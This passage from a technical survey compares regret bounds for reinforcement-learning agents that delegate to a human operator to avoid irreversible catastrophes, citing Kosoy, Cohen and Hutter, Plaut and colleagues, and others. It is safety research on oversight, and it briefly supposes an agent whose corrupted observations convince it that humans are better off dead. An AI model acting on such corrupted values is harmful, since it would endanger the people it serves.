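| 10^16 | 1 in 250 trillion | 0.02 | 0.008 |

A growth condition is therefore needed again, with the leakage shrinking as the horizon lengthens. Sane operators needed no such condition because they never made a fatal error. No theorem could avoid it entirely here, since an agent that needs even one extra round to learn what to do loses a share δ of the future.

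A real dam's chance of failing does not fall because a machine plans further ahead. With δ and m fixed, the bound first falls as the horizon grows and then rises. It is lowest when the horizon equals the mean time between disasters, 1/δ, where it is about (mδ)^(1/4) + mδ. If disaster has a 1 per cent chance of striking each year and takes a year to avert, the lowest bound is about 0.33, again with the constant set to 1. If it takes a month to avert, the lowest bound is about 0.17. With this δ and rounds that each last a minute, the operator can also slip only once in about 53 million dangerous rounds.

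### Recognising a plan without being able to find it

Kosoy's own example separates finding a solution from recognising one. A plan is a string of n binary digits, and only one plan averts the catastrophe. On each round, the agent or operator can add a 0, add a 1 or erase the last digit. Once the string is complete, choosing 0 or 1 carries out the plan, and any wrong plan leads to catastrophe. Each round spent writing or erasing also has a probability δ of ending in catastrophe.

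The operator can't find the plan and chooses at random among the three actions while the string is incomplete. But they recognise a finished plan. They carry out the right plan with probability ε and otherwise erase its last digit. They carry out a wrong plan only with probability δ.

Kosoy sets the horizon to order n^6 and δ to order n^(-5). The regret bound is then of order n^(-1/4), which tends to 0 as plans get longer. An operator acting alone needs on the order of 2^n rounds to come across the right plan, so their chance of averting the disaster tends to 0.

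With n = 30, the horizon is 729 million rounds and δ is one in 24 million. Someone who knew the plan could write it down with a risk of disaster of about one in 800,000. The operator, searching among a billion plans, has less than a 1 per cent chance of success. The general bound is not much use at this size, since n^(-1/4) is 0.43. It drops to 0.1 only at n = 10,000, where the horizon is 10^24 rounds.

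A simple procedure does far better. Suppose the agent knows that one of ten plans is right and that ε is 0.1. It writes out the first plan and delegates. If the operator erases the last digit, the agent restores it and delegates again, up to 100 times, before moving on to the next plan. The procedure takes at most about 2,600 rounds, and its chance of failure is below 0.02 per cent.

The agent succeeds because it starts with ten candidates. The theorem keeps the number of hypotheses fixed while the number of possible plans doubles with each digit. An agent that considered all billion plans equally likely would have to show them to the operator one by one, and a catastrophe would almost certainly happen first. The theorem shows how an agent can safely use knowledge that its operator lacks, but only if that knowledge is already in the agent's prior.

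Kosoy notes that her example resembles Christiano's proposal for "approval-directed" agents, which choose actions according to whether an overseer would approve of them. In her example, the operator approves a plan by carrying it out.

She considers the remaining requirement, full sanity in safe states, reasonably realistic. Roughly, it means the agent can rearrange the world in a way the operator would endorse, without destroying much value, until the operator could prevent any remaining catastrophe. The rearrangement might even include building other agents and shutting down the original one. The operator's choices would then have no further effect, so they would be trivially optimal. The requirement still excludes a world where new dangers the operator couldn't prevent keep appearing and the agent can never make the operator's judgement sufficient.

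### Losses that arrive too late

The theorems for sane operators assume a finite Markov decision process. Kosoy believes they extend well beyond this, for example to finite processes where the agent can't fully observe the state. But she constructed a counterexample to show that they can't cover every environment.

The agent has three actions, a, b and c, and two possible observations, one worth a reward of 1 and the other 0. Action c means "commit", and only its first use matters. The agent gets no rewards before it commits. If it commits on round n, rewards arrive between rounds n and 2n, then stop forever. The frequency of rewards in that period is the share of a among the actions before the commitment in world A, and the share of b in world B. This is like sowing a field with two kinds of seed when only one kind will grow and nothing sprouts until the sowing is over.

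In world A, the best policy is to take a until about round 0.69t and then commit, which gives a utility of 0.25. World B is the same with b in place of a.

The operator knows which world it is in and when to commit, but until then it chooses between a and b by coin toss. Each wrong action lowers the frequency of rewards by 1/n for n rounds, so it loses one reward in total, or at most about 1/t of the value. By the standards of sanity this is a trivial mistake, and the operator makes the right choice half the time.

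Kosoy checks this with a trial definition of sanity for arbitrary environments. The operator must take an optimal action with probability at least ε, and an action with loss L with probability at most e^(-βL). β must grow, but it may grow more slowly than t. If the horizon is a million and β = t^0.7, an action that loses one reward may have a probability of up to 98 per cent, so an operator who tosses a coin to decide whether to take it is well within the limit.

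An agent in this situation has no evidence about whether a or b is better. In the setting with observable rewards, it would normally find out by trying both, but here the rewards come only after it has committed. The operator's coin tosses don't help either. Kosoy argues that the two worlds look identical until someone commits, and by then it is too late to change anything.

The agent can learn slightly earlier, from whether the operator commits. If the agent has taken only a, the operator commits on round 0.69t in world A but keeps tossing the coin in world B. The agent cannot learn anything by asking earlier, because the operator never commits before that round in either world. The table compares three strategies.

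| Strategy | Utility in world A | Utility in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Take a until round 0.69t, then commit | 0.25 | 0 |
| Alternate between a and b until round 0.69t, then commit | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Take a until round 0.69t and delegate; if the operator doesn't commit, take b until round 1.42t, then commit | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Even the third strategy loses more than half the value in world B. By a rough calculation, every strategy has a regret of at least 0.08 in one of the two worlds, however long the horizon. The two hypotheses therefore do not form a learnable class.

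This doesn't contradict the theorem for finite Markov decision processes, which keeps the number of states fixed as the horizon grows. Here the state must include a count of how often the agent has taken each action, so the number of states grows with the horizon. A β-rational operator would also avoid the problem, because their most likely action must be exactly optimal. They would favour action a in world A, perhaps very slightly, and the agent could detect the preference by asking often enough.

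Kosoy suggests two remedies but gives neither as a theorem. One is a stricter condition on the operator that also rules out small losses in the distant future, though she worries it may be too strict. The other, which she prefers, is to use incomplete models of the environment, which predict some aspects of the world and leave the others open. The incomplete counterpart of a Markov decision process might be a game in which an arbitrary opponent controls whatever the model leaves open. Restrictions on such models might be acceptable where restrictions on the world itself are not.

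Another way to get a guarantee in general environments is to lower the benchmark. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Cohen, 2026) proves sublinear regret in such environments relative to the best of the agent's operators. This benchmark can be much easier to match than the optimal policy, as in Kosoy's counterexample, where the operator tosses coins.

### What a vanishing risk promises

Cohen's earlier post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, asks whether designers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the long run. Suppose an agent correctly learns what people value from what it observes. Since it can learn almost any set of values, some sequence of observations would convince it that every human is better off dead. Cosmic rays could, with a tiny but positive probability, flip exactly the bits in its memory that produce this sequence. So nobody can guarantee with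 probability 1 that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime. The agent should still be safe in the long run, because the share of flipped bits settles at a low rate that a competent learner can allow for. Cohen is willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays, and the post concludes only that the argument complicates the question of what designers should aim for.

Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning is safe "not just asymptotically". This is right in the sense that a regret bound also covers the early rounds. An agent that is safe only in the long run could cause a disaster on round 5 and behave perfectly from then on. A regret bound limits this to a small probability, because an early disaster would destroy nearly all the value.

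That probability depends on when the disaster happens. Suppose the best policy earns 1 on every round, the agent's regret is at most 0.01, and an avoidable trap reduces all later rewards to 0. The agent's chance of entering the trap near the start can be at most about 1 per cent. For a trap on round t, where 37 per cent of the value remains, the limit is 2.7 per cent. By round 5t, less than 1 per cent of the value remains, so the agent could be certain to enter the trap and still meet the bound. A designer who cares about those rounds has to choose a longer horizon. Kosoy explains in the discussion that the agent then needs more confidence before it acts alone, although impending catastrophes change this trade-off because caution takes time.

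The guarantee permits some risk at every horizon, but a designer can make that risk as small as they like by considering long enough horizons, provided that the assumptions continue to hold. According to one reader of the exchange, the assumptions are that the world is a Markov decision process and that the human can recognise which actions lead to catastrophe.

Cosmic rays that destroy value at a rate no policy can change add no regret, so terrible things could happen even if the regret bound were zero. If cosmic rays instead corrupt the agent's observations at a steady rate, the theorems don't apply, because a locally sane operator must be able to avoid corruption with certainty. Kosoy's repair permits leakage, but only in dangerous states.

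Another commenter thought the post's title claimed too much, since the post showed only that nobody yet had stronger results. They expected an agent that learns values properly to have a "probably approximately correct" bound, meaning that by a given time the agent is close to optimal, except with a probability that shrinks as time passes. They thought such a bound was probably achievable in Markov decision processes but probably not in general environments.

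Kosoy was more hopeful about general environments. She proposed assuming that, catastrophes aside, the operator never strays too far from the optimal course, measured by the time needed to return to it. A commenter objected that returning is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy answered that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption can hold approximately and the guarantee will be correspondingly approximate.

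This answer leaves out losses that accumulate from small mistakes, as her own counterexample shows. Each toss of the coin between a and b is superficially reasonable and loses at most one reward. But at a horizon of a million, the operator makes about 350,000 wrong choices before it is time to commit, and nobody can undo them.

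## Guarantees measured against the operator's own performance

In the example where rewards arrive only after a commitment, no agent can come close to the optimum, because the operator chooses between a and b by coin toss. But an agent that tosses the same coins and commits when the operator would commit matches the operator's utility of about 0.125. Several theorems define regret as the operator's expected performance minus the agent's, so they need no rationality parameter or growth condition.

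The two kinds of regret are related by a sum:

regret against the optimum = (best policy's utility − operator's utility) + regret against the operator

The theorems bound only the last term. If the operator takes the rewarding action on 88 per cent of rounds and idles on the rest, an agent with no regret against the operator can still lose 12 per cent of the value. The agent may also walk into a trap on the first round if the operator would have done so.

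An agent that delegates every round has no regret relative to the operator's own performance. A regret bound alone would therefore be worthless, so the theorems also require the number of questions to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Most of them weight a fixed number of rounds, T, equally instead of discounting later ones, but T plays the same role as the horizon t.

### Avoiding catastrophe as well as the operator

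In a 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues study a setting where the only goal is to survive. Each round, the agent sees an input, a list of n numbers describing the situation, and either acts or delegates. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe on that round, and the overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities over T rounds. Regret is the operator's chance of survival minus the agent's.

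This regret must itself tend to 0. Requiring only that the average regret per round tend to 0 would be far too weak. For example, an extra risk of T^(-1/2) per round vanishes as T grows, but when T is one million, the extra risk is 0.001 per round and the agent's chance of surviving every round is about e^(-1000).

The agent never observes how safe an action was. It learns only from the operator's choices, so it needs a way to apply them to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization" instead of using Bayesian inference, which is often infeasible to compute. If two situations are a distance d apart, copying the operator's action from one to the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most Ld, where L is a constant the agent doesn't need to know.

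This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even if the operator never errs.

The proof uses inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose the agent acts for a million rounds and asks 1,000 questions, there are 10,000 sections, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections never receive an answer, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each adding an average risk of one in 40,000, which leaves it with about a 0.001 per cent chance of survival.

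The operator in this proof follows an arbitrarily complicated rule. A simple rule makes the problem solvable. Suppose the input is the wind speed, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a pilot flies a drone below some cut-off and lands it above. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for one-dimensional rules like this, where the range splits into at most K stretches with the same action throughout each stretch:

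1. Divide the range into intervals of length 1/g.
2. Delegate the first time an input falls in an interval, and repeat that answer on later visits.
3. After T/g rounds in one interval, split it in half and delegate in any half that has no answer yet.

The regret is at most 2LKT/g², and the number of questions is at most (D + 4)g, where D is the distance between the lowest and highest input. The table applies these formulas to the drone, with L = 1, K = 2, D = 1 and g = T^0.75.

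| Rounds T | Bound on the added chance of catastrophe | Cap on questions | Cap as a share of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.004 | 158,000 | 16% |
| 10^9 | 0.00013 | 28 million | 2.8% |
| 10^12 | 0.000004 | 5 billion | 0.5% |

The agent can err only in an interval that contains the cut-off, where neither action is much more dangerous than the other. In standard online prediction, where every error counts the same, an adversary who picks the wind speeds could force errors indefinitely. Here, the forced errors get closer and closer to the cut-off, so they matter less and less.

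The general theorem allows inputs with n dimensions and combines two rules. The first is Hedge, a standard learning method that gives a weight to each policy the operator might have and lowers the weights of policies that contradict the operator's answers. The agent follows a policy drawn at random by weight, and occasionally delegates at random to get new answers. Under the second rule, the agent delegates whenever the operator has taken the proposed action only in situations distant from the current one.

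Hedge limits the number of errors, and the distance rule limits the risk each one adds. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, when n = 1 the agent makes T^(1/3) errors that each add a risk of T^(-2/3), so the total added risk is T^(-1/3). The number of questions grows like T^(5/6). For general n, the total added risk shrinks like T^(-1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

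The agent must know a simple enough class of policies that includes the operator's. A class with finite VC dimension is simple enough if the inputs are random enough that they don't concentrate on a tiny set of situations. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. If an adversary chooses the inputs, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

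Plaut and colleagues show that without local generalization, no algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions can avoid catastrophe, even for simple classes, because a single departure from the operator's choice could then be catastrophic even in a familiar situation.

The guarantee measures the agent against the operator, so it is weak when the operator is unsafe. If the operator's actions carry a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe on every round, the operator's chance of surviving 100,000 rounds is 0.005 per cent. Even an agent that is certain to cause a catastrophe then has a regret of only 0.00005. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee becomes trivial in such cases. They argue that a high-stakes application should have an operator who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon the application if no such person exists. For the agent to be safe, the operator's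 fatal errors must therefore still become rarer as the number of rounds grows, although the theorem holds without this condition.

### Earning as much as the operator

An agent could survive as often as its operator and accomplish nothing. The 2024 paper ends with the question of whether an agent can also earn high reward in a world with irreversible actions and no resets, and Plaut and colleagues answer yes in their 2025 follow-up. They define regret as the total reward the operator would earn in T rounds minus the agent's total, with both starting from the same state. The agent and operator then follow separate paths, so an agent that goes to Hell when the operator would have gone to Heaven loses a full reward in every later round. The number of states can be infinite.

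The proof shows that an agent that avoids catastrophe well enough also earns nearly as much reward as the operator. The agent never observes what counts as a catastrophe, so it behaves the same way under every definition. The survival guarantee therefore holds at once for all definitions that satisfy local generalization.

This makes it possible to choose the definition afterwards to suit the proof. Suppose the survival guarantee limits the agent's total added risk to R. By choosing definitions that track movements between states, Plaut and colleagues show that the agent is at most R less likely than the operator to be in any given set of good states. Being in worse states therefore lowers its expected reward by at most R per round, and its own choices of action lower it by at most R in total. Over T rounds, the regret is at most (T + 1)R. If R is 0.001 over a million rounds, the agent loses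 at most about 1,000 units of reward.

The argument also requires local generalization for the environment's transitions. Copying the operator's action from a similar state must lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state.

Regret and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. The next table shows how many rounds T it takes for this quantity to fall to T/10, with constants set to 1 and logarithmic factors omitted.

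| Numbers needed to describe a state, n | Growth of regret and questions | Rounds until both fall to 10% of T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10^4 |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10^6 |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 10^12 |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10^22 |

The number of small regions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension, and the agent may need an answer in each. Plaut and colleagues expect that a record of the operator's earlier decisions could improve the bounds greatly. They don't consider the algorithm ready for use, because it takes a lot of computation and has to measure the similarity of situations perfectly. That requirement amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

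Only two earlier papers are known to give regret bounds for rewards in environments with irreversible actions when the agent can get help. The bound in Maillard et al. (2019) depends on how bad an irreversible action can be and is linear in the worst case. Kosoy's 2019 theorem requires finitely many states and hypotheses, but its agent can far surpass a careful operator who finds the best action only one time in ten.

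Plaut and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover that operator, because it assumes that the operator always takes the same action in the same state. This consistency assumption replaces an assumption about how good the operator's choices are. A person who slips at random, or who decides differently when tired, violates it unless the description of the state includes the cause. The proof needs the assumption because the policy class must contain a policy that matches the operator's answers perfectly. Plaut and colleagues note that without a perfect match, the usual bounds are too weak to give sublinear regret in the final step.

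### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an operator who chooses at random and an environment that depends on the entire history. The agent observes its rewards. It has a countable list of models of the world and another of models of the operator, and each list must contain the truth. On every round, the agent does the following:

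1. Rank the world models by probability, and keep the most probable ones until together they exceed a fixed share c of the total, such as 95 per cent.
2. Find the policy that earns the most in the worst of these worlds. Its worst-case value is the pessimistic value.
3. Draw one world model and one operator model at random according to their probabilities, and calculate what that operator would earn in that world.
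4. Delegate if this amount exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is 0. Otherwise follow the policy from step 2.

(Cohen and Hutter write the share c as β, but it has nothing to do with rationality.)

For example, a robot must cross a river by a slow ford or by one of two bridges, one of which is rotten. If each bridge is equally likely to be rotten, the robot keeps both world models, so each bridge has a worst-case value of 0, while the ford has 0.6. In some of the random draws, the operator uses the sound bridge and earns 1, so the robot sometimes delegates. If it sees the operator cross the north bridge safely, it can discard the model in which that bridge is rotten.

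Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, any shortfall in the value of the agent's policy relative to the operator's tends to 0. The probability of delegating also tends to 0. Neither result includes a convergence rate. They knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general, but *Golden Handcuffs*, a later paper by Cohen, proves sublinear regret against the best of several operators.

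The 2020 result compares the agent with the operator starting from whatever history the agent has reached. An agent that did irreversible damage early on would still satisfy the guarantee if it then did as well as the operator could from that point. A separate theorem, which covers the agent's whole lifetime, protects against irreversible mistakes. For any event that a program can check for within certain limits on time and memory, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if its designers never described or thought of the event.

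The proof constructs a second world model that makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Observations made before the event cannot distinguish the two models. If c is high enough, the second model always remains among the worlds the agent considers. Causing the event then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent chooses something else or delegates.

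The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − c)/w, where c is the share of its probability that the agent considers and w is the twin's prior probability. If w is one in 10,000, c must be at least 99.9999 per cent to guarantee a risk of at most 1 per cent. The bound also applies to good events, because the agent is pessimistic about anything unprecedented. For example, it will probably leave the first use of a new safety device to the operator.

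The theorem allows the event to happen for the first time on a delegated round, and one of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows why this matters. An operator tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. At any level of pessimism, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above half, so it does better than the operator.

Suppose the event is that an observer becomes 99 per cent sure the coin is biased. This would probably never happen if the operator made every choice, but it is certain to happen with the agent involved. A very pessimistic agent probably won't cause the event itself, so usually its choices bring the observer close to 99 per cent certainty, and one ordinary toss by the operator then provides the remaining evidence. Likewise, an operator who would never cause a disaster alone might cause one from a situation the agent has created.

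### Copying what the operator would do

An agent that imitates the operator closely enough needs no theory of rewards. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, the imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns to that action, and delegates to the operator with the remaining probability. The only assumption is that the operator's policy is on a countable list, and that policy may be random and may depend on the whole history.

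Let θ be the probability that the agent delegates on a given round. One theorem shows that the expected sum of θ³ over all rounds is at most |A|(24/w + 12)/α³, where |A| is the number of actions, w is the prior probability of the true model, and α sets how unlikely a model may become before the agent ignores it. By Hölder's inequality, the expected number of delegations in the first T rounds is at most T^(2/3) times the cube root of this bound. Kosoy's bound on delegations to β-rational operators has the same exponent, but this theorem does not assume that the operator is rational.

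The constants are very large, and a simulation in the paper shows how far they are from typical behaviour. In it, a travel agency employee chooses restaurants for three clients by deciding on four features, such as a Michelin star. For each client, the employee asks for each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models. A client leaves once the choices clearly depart from the right probabilities.

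In 20 runs of 32,768 rounds each, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions per run, about 4 per cent of the requests it could expect, and no client left. For T below about 10^50, the theorem's cap exceeds the number of rounds.

The paper's main result limits how much more likely the agent can make an event than it would be if the operator always acted. If the true model is among those the agent considers, the agent is no more likely to take any given action by itself than the operator would be. Delegating with probability θ adds at most θ times the operator's probability. Each round therefore multiplies the probability of any course of events by at most 1 + θ, provided the environment responds the same way whoever acts. If the agent delegates with probability 10 per cent on 20 rounds and acts alone on all others, an event with a one in a million chance under the operator has at most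 about a seven in a million chance under the agent. An event that the operator would never cause keeps a probability of 0.

The published theorem uses this idea to give a bound that doesn't require knowing θ, but the bound is extremely weak. With two actions, a prior of w = 50 per cent on the true model, α = 0.05 and 1,000 rounds, it is below 1 only for events whose probability under the operator is less than about 10^-4,280. The agent may also ignore the true model at some point, with probability up to α/w, or 10 per cent here.

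The imitator copies the operator's mistakes as faithfully as everything else. If the operator idles on 12 per cent of rounds, the imitator does too, whereas the pessimistic agent could use its rewards to improve.

### Corrections and chosen demonstrations

The human can also step in without being asked. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) compares the agent's behaviour with how the human would have acted, and bounds how often the agent surprises the human, who then corrects it.

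A simple example shows why such a bound is possible. Suppose the person's goal is one of 1,000 candidates, and each task offers two options. The agent takes the option that more of the remaining candidates favour. Whenever that option is wrong, the person's correction eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. The person therefore corrects the agent at most nine times, however many tasks there are.

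This count doesn't grow with T, but every correction comes after a mistake. If the first mistake is fatal, the agent never benefits from the other eight corrections. Delegation requires more questions because the agent has to ask before it knows whether its own choice would have been wrong.

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent chooses where to ask for a demonstration. It starts with a prior over reward functions, updates it after each demonstration, and finally produces a policy for the unknown reward. This policy is meant to be "probably approximately correct", which means that with high probability its performance is close enough to the best.

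The method, PAC-EIG, selects demonstrations by expected information gain, the same quantity Kosoy uses to show that the agent learns something from every answer, but it measures information about the quality of the final policy. Suppose two candidate reward functions disagree only about a room that the robot never needs to enter. A demonstration there could remove much of the uncertainty about the reward without improving the policy. The choice of criterion matters because, as the paper shows, an earlier heuristic for requesting full demonstrations can prevent the agent from learning at all.

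The paper proves a bound on the expected number of demonstrations and presents this as the first such guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning with imperfect demonstrators. Kosoy's 2017 theorem also covers an imperfect operator who acts on request, but it bounds the loss over the entire run. A PAC guarantee concerns only the agent's final policy, so it doesn't by itself limit the damage a bad demonstration might do along the way.

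### The results side by side

The table gives total regret over the run, leaving out constants and logarithms. Kosoy's two theorems are the only ones here that guarantee near-optimal reward throughout a run in which mistakes can be irreversible, but both assume a limit on how harmful the operator's choices can be.

| Result | Assumption about the operator | Benchmark | Regret | Questions | Irreversible mistakes |
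|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, 2017 | β-rational, with β growing faster than t^(2/3) | Optimal policy | Sublinear; t^(2/3) if β grows at least as fast as t | t^(2/3) | Allowed |
| Kosoy, 2019 | Sane: never takes a fatal action and sometimes takes an optimal one | Optimal policy | t^(3/4) | t^(1/4), with high probability | Allowed |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Consistent policy from a known, simple class | Operator's chance of survival | T^(-1/(2n+1)) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | Allowed |
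| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Consistent policy from a known, simple class | Operator's total reward | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Allowed |
| Cohen and Hutter | Any policy on a countable list | Operator's value from the present history | Gap tends to 0, with no rate | Frequency tends to 0, with no rate | Allowed; a separate theorem covers unprecedented events |
| *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* | Any policy on a countable list | Operator's behaviour | No reward bound; limits how far behaviour diverges | T^(2/3) | Allowed |
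| *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Corrects the agent when surprised | How the human would have acted | Bounded number of surprises | One correction per surprise | No protection before the first correction |
| *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Gives imperfect demonstrations | Near-best final policy, with high probability | No bound on losses while learning | Bounded expected number | Outside the guarantee while learning |
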